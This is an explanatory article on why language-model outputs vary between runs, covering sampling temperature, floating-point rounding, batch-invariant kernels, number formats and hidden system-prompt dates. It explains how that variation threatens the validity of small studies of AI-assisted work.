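# Nondeterministic LLM outputs and the validity of small studies of AI-assisted work

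## What is being compared, and where chance enters

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. The same model can produce different outputs from the same prompt, even with the same settings. This nondeterminism matters to researchers who measure whether people work better with AI than without it. Many of their studies are small, with a handful of AI outputs or tasks, or a few dozen participants, so the results may depend on which outputs the model happened to generate.

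In an invented example, twenty analysts each write a one-page sales forecast for the same company. Researchers pick ten of them at random to use a chatbot, and the other ten work without it. An expert marks the forecasts out of 100 without knowing which analysts had used the chatbot. The chatbot group averages 72 and the other group 66, and the researchers report that the chatbot raised the quality of the work by six points.

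Suppose the researchers could return to the same afternoon and send every prompt again, word for word. The analysts, the company and the expert would all be the same, but the chatbot's replies would not. An analyst who first received a sound estimate of the market might now receive one with an arithmetic slip, and might miss the slip. Another analyst would have better luck. The group's average could come out at 75 or at 68, and a reader of the published study could not know whether six points came from a typical afternoon or a fortunate one. (The replay is idealised. An analyst who saw a different first reply would probably also type a different second prompt, which could carry the two afternoons further apart, or bring them back together if the analyst caught the slip.)

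### Tokens, runs and agents

An LLM generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly this choice favours the most probable token. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, and at zero the software should always pick the most probable one.

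A run is one complete generation from a given prompt. For a chatbot, that means one reply. For an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, it means one whole attempt at the task. Runs of an agent can differ greatly because the result of each step feeds into the next. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that handles a refund dispute. Given the same message, the agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. The customer's treatment therefore varies between runs, whereas two chatbot replies may differ only in wording.

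### Three study layouts

Researchers call each condition in a comparison an arm, so the invented study has a chatbot arm and an unaided arm. There are three common ways to build the AI arm, and the choice affects how much harm an unlucky run can do.

In a **shared-output design**, one or a few AI outputs represent the whole AI condition, and many people rate or use them. For example, two hundred teachers might all grade the same chatbot-written essay and the same student-written essay. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) partly follows this design, because the researchers generated ideas with ChatGPT before the experiment and showed them to participants as examples.

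In an **own-session design**, each participant prompts the model separately and gets separate outputs, as the ten analysts did. Researchers often call such a trial an uplift study, meaning that it measures how access to AI changes human performance. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an uplift study in which five participants tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, and compares attempts made by hand with attempts made alongside an AI agent.

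In a **model-only arm**, the model does the task from a fixed prompt, without a participant. For example, a researcher might give a model an exam and compare its marks with those of a class. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) compared 60 runs of GPT-4 with 199 business students. The researchers started each run from scratch, so nothing carried over from one to the next.

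### What goes into one score

Suppose one of the analysts in the chatbot group scored 81. At least four things besides the chatbot's general usefulness affected that mark. The first is the task, since some companies are easier to forecast than others and a chatbot may know more about one industry than another. The second is the analyst, since analysts differ in skill, in how well they prompt and in how carefully they check. The third is the run, for the reasons above. The fourth is the rater, since a second expert might have given the same page 74, and so might the first expert on a different day.

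A single mark of 81 is not enough to separate these. To isolate the effect of the run, a researcher has to vary only the run and keep the task, the person and the rater fixed. That is awkward with people, who remember the task the second time. Run variance (the variance in an outcome across repeated runs of the same prompt on the same task) is much simpler to measure in a model-only arm, where each run can start with no memory of earlier runs.

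Readers often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error. The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically fall from their average. The standard error measures how far the average itself would typically fall from the true value if researchers repeated the study with new samples. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of blood sugar readings from 36 people with a standard deviation of 30 units. Dividing 30 by the square root of 36 gives a standard error of 5 units. If the ten marks in the chatbot group have a standard deviation of 12 points, the same calculation gives their average of 72 a standard error of about 3.8 points. The other group's average of 66 also has a standard error.

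The calculation holds only if the ten marks are independent, so it matters what the researcher counts as one observation. This is called the unit of analysis. Parsons, Teare and Sitch (2018), in *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, distinguish it from the experimental unit, the smallest thing that an experimenter can independently assign to a treatment. In their example, a laboratory takes one blood sample from each patient and runs the same assay on it several times. The repeats show how consistent the assay is, but they give no useful information about how patients differ. Counting them as extra patients is called pseudoreplication. It inflates the apparent sample size and, as *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* warns, produces more false positives.

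It is easy to make the same mistake in studies of AI. If two hundred teachers grade one chatbot essay, the study has two hundred observations of teachers but only one of the chatbot. If a model answers one exam question fifty times, the study has fifty observations of runs but only one of questions. Whether this is a mistake depends on the conclusion, since fifty runs are plenty for a claim about how the model does on that question but very little for a claim about how it does on exams.

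Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 or 90 percent. By the standard formula that Parsons and colleagues give, a two-arm study needs about 84 people in each arm to have 90 percent power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which is six points in the invented study. With ten people in each arm, the study has that much power only for differences of about 17 points or more. Run variance makes this somewhat worse because it widens the scatter in the AI arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also notes that effects detected in underpowered studies tend to be overestimates, because only an unusually large observed difference reaches statistical significance.

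### Rerunning, rewording and changing the model

People who call an LLM "inconsistent" may mean that its output changes when they send an identical prompt again (run variance) or when they reword the request (sensitivity to wording). They may also mean that the same prompt gets different results from another model or a newer version of the same one. A model can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

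In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) explain the difference between rerunning and rewording a prompt by comparing them to an older practice in social science, in which human coders sort texts into categories. Rerunning a prompt is like giving one coder the same texts twice, while rewording it is like giving the texts to several coders. Just as a consistent coder may still disagree with other coders, a prompt that gives stable results when rerun may give different results when reworded.

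Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, adds the choice of model to prompt wording and run-to-run variation, and treats all three as separate sources of error in a score. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model share any quirks of that prompt and model, so agreement among them supports a claim only about that combination. In data that Kishore simulated to illustrate the point, agreement among repeated runs was about .93, where 1 is complete agreement. The figure for a single score fell to .74 when the calculation also included variation across other wordings and models that a researcher could equally well have chosen. Lowering the temperature would not have closed that gap, because temperature affects only the variation between runs.

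The boundaries are less clear in practice. Rewording a prompt to add a criterion changes the task, and Kishore would call the result a different instrument. Providers also update models, sometimes without notice, so a researcher who resends a prompt after a month may be testing a new model without knowing it. For this reason, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) treats stability over time separately from run-to-run variability and suggests that evaluators specify a locked version. In an own-session design, participants write their own prompts, so two analysts' outputs differ because of both wording and run-to-run chance. Only rerunning each analyst's prompts would separate the two effects.

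### Which conclusions run variance threatens

In *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of their textbook on experiments, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) sort doubts about a causal conclusion into four kinds.

| Kind of validity | General question | In the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion validity | Do treatment and outcome vary together, and how strongly? | Is a gap of six points more than chance would produce? |
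| Internal validity | Did the treatment cause the difference? | Did the chatbot raise the marks, or did the better analysts happen to get it? |
| Construct validity | What general ideas do the particulars of the study represent? | Does this chatbot stand for "AI assistance", and the expert's mark for "quality"? |
| External validity | Does the effect hold for other people, settings, treatments and measures? | Would other analysts, tasks or models give the same gap? |

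On one view, validity is a property of the inferences drawn from a study, not of its design. The same data can strongly support the claim that one essay got higher marks than another, but barely support the claim that chatbots write better essays than students.

In an own-session design, chance affects each participant's score separately. Marks in the AI arm vary more, but a correct analysis needs no special adjustment because the standard deviation already includes this variation. The extra variation threatens statistical conclusion validity by lowering power. Run variance fits best under inconsistent delivery of the treatment in Shadish and colleagues' list of threats. They add that inconsistency is not a fault when variation from person to person is part of the treatment. That is surely true of a chatbot in ordinary use, so a researcher who wants to know what happens when people get one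 should probably leave the variation in and recruit more people.

Some epidemiologists would object that "with the chatbot" is then not one treatment. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes an imaginary trial that assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week. Some ride over hills and others on the flat, so the trial really has two treatments, which may affect the same rider differently. By that reasoning, the chatbot arm contains as many treatments as there are outputs. But VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, describe settings in which ignoring such hidden versions does not lead to wrong inferences, and run-to-run chance looks like a fairly harmless case. For a given prompt, the analyst's skill does not affect which output comes up, so the group average estimates the effect of having the chatbot, across good and bad runs.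 A model update halfway through the trial is a more serious problem, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists it as a threat to internal validity.

The shared-output design is much more exposed to chance in the chatbot's output. If the chatbot happens to produce an unusually good essay, all two hundred teachers grade that essay. Recruiting another two hundred shrinks the standard error of that essay's average mark, but this average may be far from the average for essays the chatbot would write. An analysis that counts teachers as the only units will then overstate the certainty of a difference that a rerun might reverse. This is a failure of statistical conclusion validity whenever the claim is about the chatbot rather than the essay, as it nearly always is. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) restates the psychologist Herbert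 Clark's 1973 argument that researchers typically want to generalize to new stimuli (the texts or pictures they show to participants) of the same type, as well as to new people.

Methodologists disagree about what else goes wrong when a study has a single stimulus. Many treat the problem as one of external validity. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, emphasize that it can damage construct validity too, since one example may be a poor representative of its category. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers should choose stimuli for internal validity instead. He has a point, because if the chatbot's essay happened to be twice as long as the student's, the teachers may have rewarded length. But Shadish and colleagues define internal validity as covering only whether the whole package, as delivered, made the difference.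 The essay's length is part of that package, so on their definition construct validity is the better label. Under either label, nobody can separate the effect of AI from the peculiarities of a single output.

If a model-only arm runs each task once, the result on any task can be skewed by the same bad luck, although good and bad runs will partly cancel over many tasks. Extra runs are usually cheap, and they let the researcher measure run variance, which is otherwise a hidden threat to statistical conclusion validity. They don't improve construct or external validity. In the GPT-4 study of strategic decisions, the researchers judged 15 runs per condition to be enough because the outputs varied little. That is a reasonable argument for the number of runs, but it applies only to their prompts and to GPT-4 as it stood in September 2024.

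## Why the same prompt produces different text

The random choice of each token is deliberate. Rounding errors in the arithmetic also shift the model's probabilities slightly from one request to the next, even when the user turns the random choice off. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) calls the random choice intentional nondeterminism and the shifts unintentional nondeterminism.

### From scores to a chosen token

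At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If token i has the logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum covers every token j in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model has written "Next year, sales will probably" and only three tokens can come next: "rise" with a logit of 2, "fall" with 1 and "stall" with 0. The table gives their probabilities at four temperatures.

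| Temperature | "rise" | "fall" | "stall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 |

At temperature 1, about one run in four predicts falling sales, and two runs choose the same token only 51 percent of the time. Most tokens are more predictable than this one, but a reply contains many of them. Even if two runs had a 99 percent chance of agreeing on each token, they would stay identical for 300 tokens only about 5 percent of the time.

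At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy decoding, and in the example it gives "rise" every time. Fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its pseudo-random choices, also makes the draw repeatable. Both methods guarantee the same text only if the logits are exactly the same in every run, and on a busy server they usually aren't.

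### How the order of addition changes a logit

Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. In a format that keeps three decimal digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each step produces 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Neither total is exact, and they differ only because the numbers were added in a different order.

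*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example. He added four numbers of very different sizes and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The true sum was zero, but he got 102 different totals.

Each logit is the result of a long chain of such sums. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does most of this work. It has many cores that calculate at the same time, and small programs called kernels divide the sums among them. To use the GPU efficiently, a server handles requests in batches, so it processes a user's prompt together with whatever other people sent at about the same time.

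Batch size affects how the kernels divide the work. A large batch has enough sums for every core to work on whole ones. In a small batch some cores would otherwise sit idle, so a kernel may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and then add up the partial totals. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, which can change the last digits of the result. The differences come from how the GPU groups a request's own numbers (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-42*), and the content of other people's prompts plays no part.

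A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for a request does not depend on which other requests are in the batch. Many commonly used fast kernels lack this property.

### From a rounding difference to a different text

Nearly all of these differences are harmless, because the top token usually leads by a wide margin. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a very small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same sequences one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of the 32,640 positions they compared, or 0.19 percent. At all 62, the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart, which means that if those two tokens were the only options, their probabilities would be closer than about 51 to 49 percent. Only 4.3 percent of all positions were that close.

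If each token in a 500-token reply had a 0.19 percent chance of changing, independently of the others, about 61 percent of replies would contain at least one change. A single change can alter the rest of the reply, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, first one by one and then at a rate of six per second so that the server had to batch them. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they rarely matched again for long. This comparison is strict, since one extra word shifts the position of every later token even if the meaning stays the same.

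Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to remove the near-ties by training models to separate their two leading tokens more widely. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this reduced the number of changed tokens by 35 percent. The share of answers whose text differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32 fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The result supports the near-tie explanation better than the first experiment alone, because the researchers altered the gaps and the changes became rarer.

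### The Thinking Machines experiment

Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba. The model produced 80 distinct completions, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so most of the splits must have come later.

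When He switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence about the cause because the model, prompt and temperature stayed the same. The figure of 80 deserves less weight because it comes from one prompt and one model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar tests on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, with 50 trials in each. Standard kernels produced between one and 18 distinct outputs per test, while batch-invariant kernels produced only one in every test.

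The new kernels were slower. He timed them on Qwen3-8B with a single GPU and 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds and the first batch-invariant version took 55. An improved kernel for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60 percent longer than the standard software.

### The older explanation

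Before He's post, a common explanation was that the GPU's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. If each thread adds its part to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which thread happens to be quickest. The result could then change even if the server processed exactly the same batch twice. He quotes a version of this account from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*

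He accepts that some GPU operations work this way, but points out that generating text with an LLM does not normally require any of them. As a check, he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results down to the last bit. By this account, a server that received the same requests in the same batches would return the same replies. He attributes the variation in replies to changes in the server's load, which users cannot see or predict.

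Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested this directly by running every sequence alone twice before putting it in a batch. No token changed between the two solo runs. But *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes tests on Nvidia GH200 chips in which a rerun matched the original bit for bit at only 30 percent of positions. The researchers traced the problem to an attention kernel in cuDNN, Nvidia's software library. With that kernel disabled, reruns matched everywhere. Someone who runs a model alone on their own machine can therefore usually expect identical reruns at temperature 0, but it would be unwise to assume so without checking.

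Hosted services are also likely to send successive requests to different GPUs, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes. If those GPUs are of different types, rounding can differ even when the batch size is the same.

### Number formats and unstable probabilities

The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that uses 7 bits for a number's digits. FP16, also 16 bits long, uses 10, and the 32-bit FP32 uses 23. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16 the total is either 1 or about 1.008, depending on the order, while in FP32 both orders give the same total.

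The study tested four open models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, its text differed between set-ups on more than 90 percent of problems in BF16, but on only 2.2 percent in FP32. The higher figure overstates the variation one person would see from changes in load alone, because the hardware also differed between set-ups.

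Yuan and colleagues also show the most likely token changing between runs. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest shift they could detect in the gap between the two leading logits was 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios are 2³ and 2¹³, exactly what the formats' precision predicts, since FP16 has 3 more significand bits than BF16 and FP32 has 13 more than FP16. Over the same 32,640 positions, batching changed the top token 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32.

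Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It used 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of examples diverged.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured changes in token probabilities rather than just changes in the chosen tokens. They gave exam questions to four models on four kinds of chip, filled the rest of each batch with other randomly chosen questions, and ran every configuration 50 times. For each token in a reply, they tracked the ten most probable candidates. Across the 50 runs, about 90 percent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percent, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. The unstable probabilities were between about 0.1 and 0.9, while those near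 0 or 1 hardly changed.

Softmax explains this pattern. The logits fluctuated by similar amounts everywhere, but the same fluctuation has less effect on probabilities near 0 or 100 percent. With only two possible tokens, adding 0.1 to one token's logit raises its probability from 50 to 52.5 percent, or from 99 to only 99.1 percent.

This unstable middle range is much wider than the near-ties that matter at temperature 0. Rounding can shift the probability of a token at 60 percent with a rival at 40, but the token is still chosen at temperature 0 because it stays ahead. Above temperature 0, the model draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so even a small shift can change the choice. Fu and colleagues correctly conclude that rounding will affect sampled text as well, though the effect is probably small compared with that of the random draw. A shift from 60 to 62 percent would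 change the chosen token in about one run in fifty, whereas the draw alone gives two runs different tokens almost half the time. For someone using a chatbot at an ordinary temperature, most of the variation between runs is likely to come from this intentional randomness.

Studies disagree on whether larger batches make the problem worse. Fu and colleagues found that the probabilities varied more in large batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical shift in the gap between the top two logits barely changed between batch sizes of 2 and 64. In one model, however, whether the gap shifted at all depended on both text length and batch size. With sequences of 512 tokens, batching never changed the gap. With 384 tokens, it changed the gap at about half of all positions in batches of 8 or 16, and at none in batches of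 32. Finding no variation in one configuration is therefore weak evidence about others.

### Deterministic modes in serving software

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models on a server, now have modes based on batch-invariant kernels, but operators must turn them on. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the program does not guarantee reproducible results by default, "for the sake of performance". Even with the right settings, it guarantees them only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

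vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as still in beta. It lists the models on which the developers have verified it, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. SGLang's mode also works above temperature 0. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that the same seed then always returns the same reply, while different seeds give different replies. A researcher can use this to collect a varied set of runs that someone else can regenerate exactly.

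Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the two modes work as claimed. They varied the batch and other things a server may change without the user's knowledge, such as whether it processes a long prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reuses stored calculations from an earlier request. Then they checked whether all the logits still matched bit for bit.

Turning on a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee determinism for every model. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons with either of two attention kernels. SGLang's mode passed them all with one kernel, but with the other it matched on only 3 of 384 comparisons between text generated token by token and the same text processed in one go. With Google's Gemma3-4B, both programs had mismatches in every category, though Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of verified models. The test is stricter than most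 researchers need, because logits can differ in the last bit without changing any tokens.

Estimates of how much deterministic inference slows a server vary widely, partly because they measure different things. When SGLang's deterministic mode came out in September 2025, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34 percent and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond and colleagues found that the slower kernels delayed every request in the batch. With eleven requests in progress, their server produced 931 tokens per second, but only 415 if one of the eleven needed a deterministic reply. *CoRun* (2026) reports a throughput loss of up to 74 percent.

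*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures. The delay per token was 1.59 to 6.34 times that of standard settings in SGLang's mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times in vLLM's. Some of the largest gaps occurred on overloaded servers where the queue kept growing.

Faster methods already exist. Xin and colleagues' system keeps most of the fast kernels and holds constant only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. When they tuned it to the expected traffic, its average delay per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard delay. LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, generates text with the fast kernels. Only for requests that need determinism, it then rechecks the text in a fixed order and regenerates everything after a mismatch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels for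 both training and use, with minimal loss of speed. Lost speed may soon be a weak reason for leaving determinism off, although the server's operator, not the user, makes that choice.

A deterministic mode makes an output repeatable without making it typical. With batch-invariant kernels, Horace He's server returned the same Feynman biography 1,000 times, so a researcher who scored every copy would have scored only one distinct output. Which biography the server returned depended on an order of addition that engineers had chosen for speed and consistency, and another fixed order might have produced a different one.

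Different text does not always lead to a different result. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the Feynman sentence are true. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at temperature 0 on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, using SGLang's standard mode at three levels of load. The wording changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. Maths problems are a lenient test because only the final number counts. An expert who marks a one-page sales forecast judges the whole page, and experiments on kernels and rounding cannot measure how much that mark would change.

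## What the person prompting the model can and cannot control

Most users can't make a server deterministic, because only its operator can turn that mode on. How much else they can hold fixed depends on how they reach the model. Many people use a chat product, such as the ChatGPT website. Researchers often use a provider's API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the provider's servers. Others download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters (weights), and run it on their own hardware.

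The table shows who controls what in each case. The system prompt is text that the model receives ahead of the user's first message.

| | Chat product | Provider's API | Open-weight model on own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Provider | Researcher for some models, provider for others | Researcher |
| Seed | Provider | Researcher on some services, without a guarantee of identical output | Researcher |
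| System prompt | Provider, though users can often add standing instructions | Researcher, but the provider may add text | Researcher |
| Model version | Provider, though users can often pick from a short menu | Researcher, until the provider retires the version | Researcher |
| Memory of earlier chats | Provider, though users can often switch it off | Researcher | Researcher |
| Tools | Provider, though users can switch some on or off | Researcher | Researcher |
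| Batch | Provider | Provider | Researcher |

The analysts in the invented sales study would be in the first column. Their chats could differ even without randomness. If one analyst has memory switched on and another doesn't, the model receives different text around the same typed prompt. The last column applies only to people who run the model themselves. A researcher who pays a hosting company to run an open-weight model gives up control of the batch, and sometimes of part of the system prompt.

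### Temperature and seeds in provider APIs

OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes replies from its Chat Completions API as non-deterministic by default. A researcher who sends the same seed and keeps every other setting the same gets what OpenAI calls "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. Each reply also includes a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI alters its systems in a way that might affect the output. A new fingerprint is a useful warning, but outputs can also differ when the fingerprint stays the same, because the batch can vary from one request to the next without any change to the system.

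OpenAI introduced the seed in November 2023 as a beta feature for two models, and has since archived the guide that explained it, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, the seed works only through Chat Completions, not through the company's other main interface, the Responses API.

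Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its Claude API, gives a temperature range of 0 to 1 with a default of 1, and lists no seed. It also states that at temperature 0 "the results will not be fully deterministic". Google's Gemini API accepts both a temperature and a seed.

Researchers can't choose the temperature for some newer models. Many of these are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature and two related sampling settings, because some values produce an error. Reasoning is always on in these models, and developers can only adjust how much effort the model puts into it. Users in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another OpenAI forum thread, report that GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano accept only a temperature of 1.

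OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature and that any value a user sends is ignored without an error message. A researcher could set the temperature to 0, receive ordinary replies, and report in good faith that the study used greedy decoding. For recent models, "temperature 0" in a methods section may therefore describe a setting that the researchers requested but the software did not apply.

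### The date in the system prompt

Even researchers who write their own system prompt may not see all of it. Providers commonly add the current date so that the model can answer questions about today. The default templates for some open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, insert the date above the researcher's own text.

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested whether the date in the system prompt affects benchmark scores. They ran nine open-weight models, from 4 to 120 billion parameters, on the same questions with every date in 2024, and changed nothing else. The questions were unrelated to the date, which the researchers checked by having one of the models classify each question.

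The table shows the gap between each model's results on its best and worst dates. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation.

| Test | Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General multiple-choice questions | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 3.8 points | 6.1 points |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
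| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| HumanEval | Writing Python functions | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |
| WMT | Translation from English into three languages | 1.5 to 1.9 BLEU | 2.8 BLEU |

The changes were large enough to alter the models' ranking. Qwen3-Next led on MMLU when the date in the prompt was 26 June, and the larger gpt-oss model led when the date was 27 June.

These gaps overstate the difference between two ordinary days, because they compare the best and worst scores of a whole year. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model on MMLU, the gap was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across dates was about half a point (0.78 percent of an average score near 67 percent), so two random dates would typically give scores about 0.6 points apart. Some of the tests are also short. GPQA has 198 questions, so the largest gap on it amounts to 12 questions.

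With the same Llama model, changing the batch size gave a standard deviation of 0.61 percent of the average score, changing the number format 0.52 percent and changing the type of GPU 0.48 percent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date matters more than any of these. That ranking is shaky because it comes from one model on one test, and they tried only three number formats and three GPUs. Their comparison with wording is more informative. Six different wordings of the system prompt produced a standard deviation of 0.78 percent, the same as changing the date. The model seems to be about as sensitive to the date, which nobody meant as an instruction, as to a deliberate rewrite of the prompt.

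No date reliably raised or lowered scores. When the researchers compared two models on the same test, both models' scores for a given date fell on the same side of their yearly averages 51 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. Scores from prompts with no date fell within the range of scores from prompts with one.

The date mostly changed answers that were already uncertain. The smaller Llama model assigned an average probability of 84 percent to its answers on MMLU questions where it gave the same answer all year, compared with 42 percent where its answer varied. Rounding errors similarly change the output mainly where two tokens are close in probability. One exception was Gemma 3 4B, which assigned an average of 89 percent even to the answers that changed.

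The date has more chances to affect a longer output. When the smaller Llama model reasoned step by step on MMLU, its scores varied more across dates, because the date altered some early tokens and the rest of the reasoning followed from them. Adding five worked examples to the prompt barely reduced the average gap on the multiple-choice tests, from 2.5 points to 2.3.

To see whether commercial models behave similarly, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API from 3 to 9 December 2025. They left the system prompt empty, set the temperature to 0 and turned reasoning off. Scores varied by up to 4 points over the week. This is weaker evidence about the date's effect, because the researchers had to wait for the date to change, and anything else OpenAI changed in the meantime could also have shifted the scores.

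### What "nondeterminism" refers to

The variation disappeared when the researchers held the date fixed. The open-weight models produced identical text every time, although tasks with random sampling also required a fixed seed and deterministic GPU settings. The researchers ran each test on GPT-5.1 twice a day, and the two scores always matched. This makes it unlikely that run-to-run chance caused the differences between days, although individual answers could have differed even when the scores matched.

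So the date study is about nondeterminism only from the user's side. The researcher sends the same prompt with the same settings on Monday and Tuesday and gets different results, but someone who could see the whole input would find two different prompts, each with a repeatable output. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They use the term nondeterminism because other researchers do, but suggest that "practical non-determinism" or "non-reproducibility" would be more accurate.

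Hydari and Iqbal point out that even random sampling is repeatable once everything that feeds into it is fixed. In principle, almost all of the variation has a cause that somebody could record. "Nondeterminism" in a study of AI-assisted work usually means the researcher couldn't see or control that cause.

Repeating a prompt fifty times in one afternoon gives a researcher fifty random draws, but all from the same date. If the date shifts the average score by a point, it shifts all fifty runs together, and the spread among them doesn't reveal the change. A researcher could find almost perfect agreement on Monday, then equally good agreement on a different answer on Tuesday. The date is also unlikely to be the only hidden input that does this. In a preliminary test, changing the user's location in the system prompt affected scores about as much as changing the date.

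### How conversations and agents enlarge small differences

All of these experiments scored single replies. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the input for the next. With Anthropic's API, for example, the researcher's software resends the earlier turns with every new message. If the first reply differs between two runs, the second input differs too, even if the user types the same words.

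A user who repeats a session usually won't type the same words, because each follow-up depends on the previous reply. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot how large the market for garden furniture is. In one run the chatbot gives a figure for all sales, and in another it gives a smaller figure for online sales only. Both are correct. After the first reply, the analyst asks what share the company could win. After the second, the analyst asks why the market is so small and whether the company should open shops. The two runs could end with different forecasts and different advice, even though the first replies may have diverged at a single word.

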